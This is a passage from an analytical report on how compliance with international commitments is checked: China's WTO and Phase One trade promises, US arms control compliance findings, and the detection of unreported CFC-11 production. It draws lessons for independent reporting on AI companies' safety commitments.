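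Several things limited the mechanism in practice. China supplied much of the information itself, and it maintained that Section 18 did not oblige it to answer members' questions in writing. Spoken answers are harder to compare from one year to the next. More than a dozen bodies shared the work, so no single author was responsible for a commitment-by-commitment account. The General Council works by consensus, so China, as a member, could block any recommendation. The reviewing bodies mostly passed on records of what members had said. The mechanism ended in 2011, whereas USTR's report has no end date.

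The transitional review was therefore weak mainly because the party under review helped decide the conclusions. The Secretariat avoids this problem by not judging compliance, and USTR avoids it by reaching its conclusions without seeking China's agreement. An AI company association that reported on its own members by consensus would have much the same weakness.

### Counting purchases under the Phase One agreement

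On 15 January 2020, after two years of rising tariffs, the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. It also made promises on intellectual property, technology transfer, farm trade and financial services. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington, began publishing a running count of the purchases. Fortune (2020) reported that his count was widely regarded as the most authoritative.

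Bown needed no special access because the agreement largely specified what to measure. It set annual dollar targets for each broad sector, with 2017 as the baseline, and listed the goods that counted by customs code. Descartes Datamyne, a company that sells trade data, put the list at 547 codes. Bown could therefore add up the monthly trade values for the listed codes. *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown, 2020) compares the total with the annual target, adjusted for how much of the year had passed.

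That adjustment makes a large difference. In early October 2020, Fortune cited his estimate that China had met only a third of its import goal for the year, but the year was not over. Through September, China had bought $65.9 billion of goods, about 53% of the $124.9 billion due by then, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics (2020). China was well behind on either measure, but readers need the year-to-date measure to judge whether it was on course.

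Both countries also record the same trade. American officials record a cargo of soybeans when it leaves, and Chinese officials record it when it arrives. For January to May 2021, Bown put China at 69% of its target on Chinese data and 62% on American data, the South China Morning Post reported. Gaps like this are normal, since goods take weeks to cross the Pacific and import values usually include freight. But to hide a large shortfall, China would have had to falsify its own figures and alter the American ones. Customs records also help with completeness, because officers record every cargo, not only the ones China wants to show.

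Bown (2022) published the final count in February of that year in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. China had bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised, or 57%. That was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) gives the sector commitments, and Bown gives the share of each full target, baseline included, that China reached:

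| Sector | Extra purchases promised for 2020–21 | Share of full target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Agriculture | $32 billion | 83% |

Others have repeated the calculation. The Congressional Research Service, using US Census data, found that China met 60% of its goods commitments, and about 57% with services included. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives a total commitment of more than $535 billion and a shortfall of more than $217 billion, which means China met about 59%. USTR doesn't break down its totals, so it is unclear why its figure for the commitment is over $30 billion higher than Bown's. By all of these figures, China fell well short of its commitments. Bown had no official standing and plainly disliked the agreement, but that matters less than it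 would for USTR's broader judgements, since anyone who suspected him of bias could download the data and check.

The Trump administration, which had signed the deal, was a less reliable source. Shortly before the 2020 election it published a report celebrating the recovery in farm sales. Bown criticises the report for ignoring the continuing trouble in manufacturing, energy and services. China came closest to its target in agriculture, but that sector made up only 14% of the covered exports. A party that reports on its own deal can judge the other side too leniently because it wants to defend the deal.

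Even this commitment was hard to measure in some respects. The agreement gave credit for aircraft "orders and deliveries", and orders can stay private. By the end of 2021 nobody had publicly announced additional orders, and aircraft sales had reached only 18% of their target. The targets were set in dollars rather than tonnes or barrels, so a rise in the oil price brought China closer to compliance even if it bought no more oil. Services don't pass through customs, and Bown's monthly tracker covered only goods.

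The count also couldn't show why China fell short. The pandemic cut tourism and business travel by 90% in 2020. Two crashes had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and the American energy industry had reportedly warned the administration that it lacked the capacity to fill the orders. But China was behind from the start, and the Congressional Research Service adds that China's efforts to get empty shipping containers back quickly may have held back American exports. China's State Council Information Office (2025) maintained that China had upheld the spirit of the contract and tried to overcome "multiple adverse factors". This defense is about blame, and it could be reasonable even though China fell short.

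Counting China's purchases also did not show that the target was worth having. Bown considered the target unrealistic from the outset. He estimated that American exports to China over 2018–21 were about 19% lower than they would have been without the trade war and the agreement. The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that the purchases and some unrelated market-opening promises let China avoid addressing the complaints about industrial policy that had started the dispute. Negotiators who want a promise they can check may end up with one that is easy to measure but doesn't address the original problem.

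### Technology transfer and subsidies

One of those original complaints was that Chinese officials made foreign firms hand over technology as a condition of doing business. In Article 2.2 of the Phase One agreement, each side promised not to "require or pressure" the other's companies to transfer technology (quoted in Price and Brightbill 2020). The ban covers informal pressure as well as formal demands, including pressure through licences and approvals. China agreed to it even though it had always denied forcing such transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

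Suppose a foreign carmaker applies for a permit to expand its factory, and an official remarks over dinner that the application would go faster if a local partner could see the battery designs. The carmaker shares the designs and gets the permit. Customs records don't show the remark. The official will deny it and the carmaker may want another permit next year, so neither has much reason to tell a reporter. If the designs later appear in the partner's products, the partner can produce a signed licence. The reporter then has to decide whether the carmaker agreed freely, because that determines whether the commitment was broken.

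The reporter would also struggle to say how common such cases are. A year without complaints could mean that the pressure had stopped or that companies had become more afraid to mention it. Nobody had an agreed count of forced transfers for 2017 to use as a baseline.

Bown looked at the fees that Chinese users pay for American intellectual property. These might rise if officials stopped pressuring companies to hand over technology, because companies might then license more of it. The fees fell slightly in 2020, but the pandemic or weaker demand could have caused that, and fees could also have risen while the pressure continued. They are therefore too weak an indicator to support a finding either way.

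An outsider can read a published regulation that requires a joint venture or a technology licence and see whether China has repealed it, but unwritten demands are harder to check. For stolen trade secrets, the Phase One agreement included a partial remedy. A company can shift the burden of proof to the accused by showing that the accused had access to its secret and used materially the same information. This is a sensible way to deal with hidden conduct, but it helps only companies willing to bring a case.

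Subsidies involve money, as purchases do, but they are much harder to count. Under WTO rules, a subsidy is roughly a financial contribution from a government or public body that gives the recipient a benefit. A cash grant in a published budget is easy to count, but for a cheap loan from a state-owned bank, the reporter needs to know the terms, whether the bank counts as a public body, and what a commercial lender would have charged. The support may also come from a city government that sells land below its value, or from a state-backed investment fund. Members have to notify the WTO of their subsidies, so a reporter can check whether the notified programmes are reported correctly, but outsiders have no separate record that would let them confirm the list is complete.

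Phase One did little to improve this. The Congressional Research Service notes the view that Chinese negotiators pushed most industrial-policy issues, including subsidies, into future talks. It adds that some American complaints about subsidies fell into grey areas of the WTO rules or outside them. Even a reporter with the loan files might therefore still have to argue about what China had promised. Among the AI commitments, the promise to run a robust insider-threat programme leaves much the same room for argument.

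### What followed from the findings

USTR's report carries no penalty, but the United States can take a finding to the WTO, where panels hear disputes between members. The United States has won all or part of several cases against China. The process can be very slow. In its 2003 edition, USTR was already reporting shortfalls in China's tariff-rate quotas, which let in a set amount of a farm product at a low tariff, but the WTO did not rule against China on unfilled quotas until 2019. Bown reports that imports of corn and wheat rose after China began to comply. USTR's 2025 edition still has an entry on how China administers the quotas.

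Some experts thought that case-by-case litigation could not deal with practices as widespread as China's, and in 2017 USTR turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate a foreign practice itself and respond with tariffs. In 2018 it found that China engaged in forced technology transfer, among other things, and it put tariffs of 7.5% to 25% on about $370 billion of imports. China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of trade. The largest penalties were therefore for breaking the promises that were hardest to check, and they were based on the complaining party's own findings, which China rejected. The WTO's reviews led to no penalties, and their designers never intended them to.

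The purchase shortfall was the clearest finding, but it had no consequences for years. Under the agreement, either side could raise a dispute, wait 90 days for a settlement and then take proportionate action. The purchase period ended on 31 December 2021, and USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's implementation only on 24 October 2025. In the notice, USTR called the agreement "a key success" of Trump's first term but said China had apparently failed to comply with it. Six days later, after the two countries had agreed a trade truce, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed that the investigation would continue. *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce*, in Transport Topics, pointed out that the investigation could give Trump leverage in later talks.

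Although Bown's figures had hardly changed in the meantime, the American government's interest in acting on them had. China's commerce ministry told Washington in February 2026 not to "shift blame", as Wang (2026) reported in *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*. That May, the Congressional Research Service was still asking what USTR might do if it determined that China had not kept the agreement.

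## The US State Department's yearly arms control compliance report

Much of the evidence behind the State Department's yearly arms control compliance report comes from intelligence agencies, whereas USTR's findings on China rest mostly on published laws and complaints from companies. Publishing that intelligence could help the country the agencies are watching, so readers have to take many of the report's findings on trust.

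The practice dates from January 1984, when President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department paper, begins its review of American findings with that report. In 1985, Congress passed a law requiring a yearly report on Soviet compliance. The current law, from 1994, also covers other countries.

### Who writes the report and who must agree

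Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the president to submit the report to Congress by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it and needs the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies. The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The concurrence requirement probably matters because it lets the intelligence director refuse to support an accusation that rests on weak intelligence, a power the law doesn't give the officials who are only consulted.

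The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers conduct in 2024, describes how compliance is assessed. The department's arms control bureau leads the work, using evidence from the intelligence agencies and from contacts with other governments. The department also considers open sources, inspections and other verification that the parties have agreed to, and anything the accused country has provided. It compares all this with the precise wording of the obligation. This process sensibly leaves the interpretation of treaties mostly to people who don't collect the secret evidence, though both groups work for the same president.

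Congress has made it harder for an administration to drop an awkward finding. If the president misses the April deadline, the intelligence director must submit a separate assessment by 15 June. Once the report has raised a significant compliance question, later editions must keep discussing it until it is resolved. Another provision, published by govinfo, the government's documents service, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the president if he or she believes the report has left out a significant case of non-compliance. The president must then have the State Department arrange a review by several agencies.

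The report also covers the United States' own conduct. The April 2025 edition finds that the United States complied with all of its obligations in 2024, including those under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had stopped sending Russia some of the data that the treaty required and was refusing to let Russian inspectors in. The State Department classes these steps as lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. That may be legally correct, but a government is not an impartial judge of its own conduct. The law requires a list of the substantive questions raised about American conduct, but the public chapter doesn't contain one. It says only that the United States carefully reviewed any "legitimate" concern that other countries formally raised.

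### Violations and concerns

The State Department grades its wording in two ways. It distinguishes binding treaties from political promises, and conduct it has judged to be a breach from conduct it only suspects. Examples from the April 2025 edition show how this works:

| Wording | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | The country broke a binding obligation | North Korea's biological weapons programme |
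| Compliance concern | The country may have broken a binding obligation, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | China's military research on toxins |
| Non-adherence | The country broke a political promise | North Korea's nuclear activities, set against its 2018 joint statement with the United States |
| Adherence concern | The country may have broken a political promise, but doubt remains | China's and Russia's pledges not to test nuclear weapons |

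This is more informative than the scorecards that give a company zero whenever they find no evidence. The State Department can also raise a concern without alleging a violation. It writes that the available evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, though it remains concerned about a lack of openness about past nuclear work. An outside body reporting on AI developers could borrow most of this vocabulary. Most of that body's findings would concern adherence, because most safety frameworks are voluntary.

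But "concern" covers a wide range of doubt. An official might be 90% sure of the facts and unsure how to read the treaty, or might have a single unreliable informant, and the public wording could be the same. Concerns can also last for decades. The department has reported questions about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since 1993. In the April 2025 edition, the department names two places where it believes China made biological weapons before joining the convention, and says it has no information showing that China dismantled the programme. China may have dismantled it without telling anyone, and readers cannot work out how likely that is.

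### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

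In the January 1984 report, the Reagan administration concluded that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The radar was too big to hide, so the dispute was about its purpose. American officials argued that its design and the direction it faced fitted early warning much better than space tracking. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site, but it did not change its explanation.

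In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty. His government had already agreed to dismantle it. So the American finding was right, and the Soviet government had falsely denied the violation for years. A denial from an accused party is weak evidence, because guilty and innocent governments would both usually issue one.

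The case is weaker evidence of how reliable the report is in general. The treaty's rule was about location and direction, which a satellite can photograph, and few findings concern anything so visible. Accused governments also rarely admit violations. Most of the accusations in these reports have never been settled to both sides' satisfaction, so nobody can calculate what share of the State Department's findings are wrong.

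### Yellow rain

The January 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia, an accusation that has held up much less well. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had announced the same accusation in September 1981. Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons produced by fungi, in samples from the region. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons.

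Scientists outside the government could examine some of the yellow spots, and they found a lot of pollen in them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, noticed that the pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. They proposed that yellow rain was the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large numbers to defecate. On a trip to Thailand, members of the group were caught in such a shower. Chinese scientists had already described a similar yellow rain in the 1970s and traced it to bees.

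American officials suggested that the samples contained pollen because the attackers had mixed it into the weapon on purpose, but it is hard to see why a weapons maker would use pollen that bees had already digested. Laboratories working for the British government and the US Army tested many samples and could not confirm the toxin results. American investigators who went back to interview refugees also had trouble corroborating the early accounts, some of which were second-hand.

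The bee explanation doesn't rule out chemical attacks on the Hmong. Some researchers still argue that the refugees' testimony and the medical evidence point to chemical attacks of some kind, and the United States has never withdrawn the accusation. But the physical evidence for a toxin weapon is very weak, and "violation" was much too strong a word. A "compliance concern" would have been easier to defend on the evidence that later became public.

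Meselson and his colleagues could challenge the finding because they had leaves, spots and published laboratory results to examine. If the administration had cited only secret intelligence, they would have had no evidence to test, and the accusation might look stronger today. The State Department's secret findings may therefore seem more reliable than its public ones only because fewer people can test them.

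### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials later traced the first suspicious Russian flight tests to 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly found it in violation of the treaty in the July 2014 report, about six years after the first suspicious test and three months after the report was due.

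The way Russia tested the missile may explain part of the delay. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, explained that Russia had first tested it from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Analysts therefore had to establish that both sets of tests involved the same ground-launched missile before they could identify a violation.

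The 2014 finding, as quoted in the U.S. Code, was that Russia had violated its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" such a missile. The public report did not name the missile, give the dates or locations of its tests, or explain how the United States knew about the violation. In a later edition, the State Department listed the kinds of information it had given Russia, such as test coordinates and the names of companies that built the missile, but did not publish the information itself. An American official first publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017.

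Russia kept denying the violation and complained that the United States had produced no proof. Once the missile's name was public, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it invited foreign military officers to see what it said was the missile's canister and launcher. The United States did not attend, and the display could not have settled much, because looking at a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly.

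Congress responded to the 2014 finding by requiring briefings at least every six months until Russia returned to compliance. It also asked the president which verification measures would show that Russia had done so. In the American view, Russia did not return to compliance. NATO governments declared in December 2018 that they agreed, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty, which ended it. NATO's support made the finding somewhat more credible, because several members badly wanted to keep the treaty. But they too relied on intelligence that the public could not see, much of it American.

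Better evidence may have emerged after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the accusation, but others can examine wreckage and flight paths. The American finding was probably right, but for most of the five years between the finding and the end of the treaty, the public had little basis for judging it except which government seemed more trustworthy.

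### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, the year it and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither has ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until they and several other countries do. Deep Cuts, an arms control project, notes that signatories still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's purpose. The State Department's report discusses Chinese testing under the heading of voluntary moratoria, so it uses the wording it applies to political promises.

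The American position has hardened over time. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the State Department said in the 2019 edition that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". It did not conclude that China had violated the ban. The next year's edition noted that China had been blocking the treaty organisation's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. The unclassified text of the April 2025 edition identified no new issues, repeated that the United States remained concerned about China and Russia, and referred readers to earlier reports.

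On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. He made the accusation nearly six years after the alleged test, and in a speech rather than in the compliance report. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that neither the April 2025 compliance report nor the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military mentioned such a test, and that it was unclear when American officials had reached their conclusion. Readers of the public report couldn't tell whether officials had reached it only recently or had put it in a classified annex years earlier.

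China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The suspicion about motive has some basis. In October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he made the accusation. A government that wants to test has a reason to conclude that a rival already has, but China may still have tested.

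Part of the disagreement may be about what the ban covers. The treaty doesn't define an explosion, but its negotiators understood it to prohibit any self-sustaining, supercritical nuclear chain reaction, however small. The American moratorium allows "subcritical" experiments, which blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting such a reaction. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, suggested that China and Russia may read the treaty as allowing small chain reactions. If so, China could sincerely deny having conducted an explosive test even if it had done what the United States considers a violation.

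At first outsiders had only the date to work with. Lewis searched public seismic data for that day and found no sign of a test near Lop Nur, China's test site. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion.

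The station belongs to the international network that monitors the test ban, so others could look at the same recording. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, confirmed that it had detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart, but said this data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found a small signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nur region. The wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

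Floyd said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level. However, Liang cites two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who concluded that, at known test sites, comparing new recordings with those of past tests may allow detection down to a few tons. The network did detect something in June 2020, but identifying the cause was harder.

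DiNanno also alleged that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The expected factor in hard rock was only 20 to 40, and China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. A 300-ton test would therefore look like one of about 4 tons if decoupled in salt, or 8 to 15 tons if decoupled in hard rock. Seismographs might well detect a decoupled test at Lop Nur, but the signal would be small enough for its cause to be disputed. Decoupling would also have been risky for China, because the National Academies considered it difficult to predict how well the cavity would work.

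The public evidence is much weaker than the accusation. A faint signal can support a claim that something happened near Lop Nur, but it can't support DiNanno's allegations that China was preparing larger tests and hid this one because it knew it was breaking a promise. If the United States has good evidence for those claims, it must come from other sources, perhaps intercepted messages or an informant. Based on the public evidence, the right finding is "not determinable". The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations of low-yield testing by China and Russia.

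Both governments could make the question easier to answer. The treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, including on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. Yeaw told the disarmament conference that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that China is alleged to carry out. A week later the two governments were discussing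 visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Visits arranged years later may not settle what happened in June 2020, but they could make future accusations easier to check.

### The case for secret evidence

Critics have long complained about how little evidence the public report gives. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected in its full title that the 2020 edition offered "little evidence". Readers who are told that a country is in violation, but not how the State Department knows, cannot tell a strong case from a weak one, or an honest mistake from a politically convenient exaggeration.

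A serious argument for still withholding evidence is that publishing it can reveal how it was collected. If the United States had published the exact time and place of each 9M729 test in 2014, Russian officials could have worked out which satellite was overhead, or which of their own staff knew the schedule, and moved the next test or arrested the informant. Publishing the evidence for one finding could therefore keep the United States from making the next one. Agencies and allies might also stop sharing their best material with a reporter that had to disclose everything.

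The law is meant to compensate for this by giving the evidence to people who can keep it secret. The report must be unclassified, but it can have classified annexes, and the State Department uses some marked SECRET and TOP SECRET. The report must summarise in detail, at least in the annexes, what the intelligence agencies know and conclude about possible non-compliance. Six congressional committees are entitled to receive it, and they include members of the opposition party, who have a reason to object if the public text goes further than the intelligence supports.

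Committee members can compare the public finding with the secret summary, but they mostly can't test whether the underlying intelligence is right. In 2002, members of Congress had access to the classified assessment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the assessment was wrong. A member who doubts a finding can't publicly explain why without revealing the evidence. The accused country may have an innocent explanation, but it may never learn exactly what it has to explain.

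The case for secrecy is weaker when someone else has a record of the same event. Publishing the time and magnitude of the alleged Chinese test probably did the United States very little harm, since the recording came from an international station, and it let seismologists show within days how much the evidence could support. The State Department could more often publish the details outsiders need to search their own data, while keeping its informants and methods secret. It could also state its confidence in each finding and whether the remaining doubt is about the facts or the law. Neither would usually reveal a source.

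A reporter on AI companies could face the same choice. Suppose an employee confidentially gives the reporter a memo saying that a developer tested a model for biological risk only after releasing it. Publishing the memo might get the employee fired and discourage others from coming forward. The reporter could instead publish the date it believes the test took place and ask the developer for the original log. If the developer refused, the reporter could record a concern and the refusal, and reserve "not met" for cases where it can show readers enough evidence to check the finding.

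## The Montreal Protocol and the unreported CFC-11 emissions

The State Department often can't publish the evidence behind its accusations, but the evidence about CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, was in the air for anyone with the right instruments to measure. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was probably still making the gas, although governments had declared almost no production.

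The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, phases out chemicals that destroy ozone. Manufacturers once used one of them, CFC-11, in aerosol cans, refrigeration and insulating foam. The parties agreed to end worldwide production of CFC-11 and other CFCs by 2010.

### How governments report and who checks the figures

The reporting rules in *Article 7*, from the Ozone Secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), require each government to declare how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported during the year, how much went into making other chemicals, and how much it destroyed. Governments must send these figures to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, within nine months of the end of the year. A country's consumption is roughly its production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to count what foam factories use.

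If the Secretariat notices a possible breach, it can ask the government concerned to explain. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), an unresolved case goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties that the others elect for two years. The committee normally meets twice a year and sends recommendations to the full Meeting of the Parties. A government can't help write the recommendation on its own case, which avoids one weakness of the WTO's transitional review of China. But the committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

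Most of this work is checking the figures that countries report. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), 197 parties had submitted figures for 2024 by July 2026, and only Armenia had not. Six countries had corrected figures that had suggested a breach, and eight had confirmed that blank cells in their forms meant zero. The Secretariat also tells importing countries what exporters claim to have sent them, so that the two governments can compare records. These checks would not reveal a factory that makes a banned chemical and sells it illegally within the same country, because its government may not know about the production and no other government has a record of the sale.

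The strongest penalty the parties have used also relied on self-reported figures. In late 2025 they suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses, after its own data showed it had exceeded its limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. North Korea might have escaped the penalty by reporting lower numbers. The parties reduce the incentive to underreport by being patient with governments that admit a problem. They had accepted a plan for North Korea to return to compliance and cautioned it several times before suspending trade.

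In late 2019, more than a year after scientists had reported the rise in CFC-11, the parties formally noted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/9* that every government due to submit data had done so. That favourable finding confirmed that governments had filed their reports, but it did not show that the figures were true or complete.

### A slower decline than expected

Old foam and cooling equipment hold a large stock of CFC-11, called the bank, which leaks out over decades after production stops. As the bank runs down, emissions should fall and the amount of CFC-11 in the air should decline faster.

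*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used readings from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Earlier projections had the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year until 2012, and by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

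A rough calculation shows why this implies new emissions. A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average, so with about 230 parts per trillion in the air, roughly 4 parts per trillion should break down each year. If the concentration falls by only 1, emissions must have replaced the other 3. In the previous decade, emissions had replaced only about 2 a year.

Montzka and colleagues used a more careful model and estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25% ± 13%. These ranges are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside any given range. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

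The increase could have had innocent explanations. One was a change in the winds, since CFC-11 lasts longer if less of it reaches the stratosphere. Montzka and colleagues ran simulations with the observed weather and found that winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But winds did not explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most emissions come from the north, so the difference usually grows when emissions do, and it did not grow in any simulation that held emissions constant after 2012.

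The gas might also have come from the bank, perhaps because builders were demolishing more old buildings. But the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years to explain the measurements. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions seemed to have fallen between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but the researchers expected the amounts to be small and thought factories would capture most of the gas.

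That left unreported production as by far the most likely explanation. The treaty's panel of technical experts later agreed, after comparing the emissions with everything governments had declared and the amount left in the bank.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The first evidence of where the emissions came from was collected at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. In autumn air samples taken there since 2009, levels of two industrial chemicals, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, had tended to rise and fall together. Eastern Asia emits large amounts of both. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them, which suggested that it was coming from eastern Asia too, but Hawaii is too far away for researchers to map the emissions or measure them well from there.

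*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) used data from two much closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When a pulse of polluted air arrives at a station, a weather model can estimate where that air has been over the previous days. With several years of pulses, researchers can work out which map of emissions best fits the readings. The paper attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern mainland China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers didn't need permission from the Chinese government, because both stations are outside China.

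This located the emissions but not necessarily the production, since a foam factory in Shandong could have bought CFC-11 made somewhere else. Later measurements reduced that doubt. After 2013, eastern China also emitted more than expected of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories can make alongside CFC-11. Emissions of both declined a year or two before those of CFC-11, as one would expect if factories in the region had made CFC-11 and then stopped, while foam makers used up what was left.

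The amount of CFC-11 they made is much less certain. Most of the CFC-11 in insulating foam stays there for years, so production must have been larger than the extra emissions. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* gives the expert panel's estimate of 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes of undisclosed production worldwide between 2007 and 2019. For comparison, production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much gas escapes when factories make foam.

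The panel's estimate also suggests that atmospheric monitoring was slow to reveal the undisclosed production. If production began in about 2007, it went on for about eleven years before anyone published evidence of it. The amounts were smaller at first, perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year until 2012, and most of that gas would have been sealed inside foam. Even after emissions rose, scientists needed several years of readings to distinguish the increase from the effects of changing weather.

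### Who made it and who knew

Atmospheric measurements don't identify the company, or even the industry, responsible for emissions. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the 2019 study could not determine which industry was responsible. Dialogue Earth reported that the technical panel considered new, unreported manufacturing the most likely explanation but did not conclude who was doing it.

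The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit that investigates environmental crime, learned more by asking foam makers. Its *Exposé of illegal CFC-11 in China tops Montreal Protocol agenda in Vienna* (2018) reported large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry. More than 85% of the companies the agency surveyed confirmed that they used the chemical. That share may not hold for the whole industry, since it depends on which companies the investigators approached. But the companies were admitting to something illegal, and their answers fitted independent measurements.

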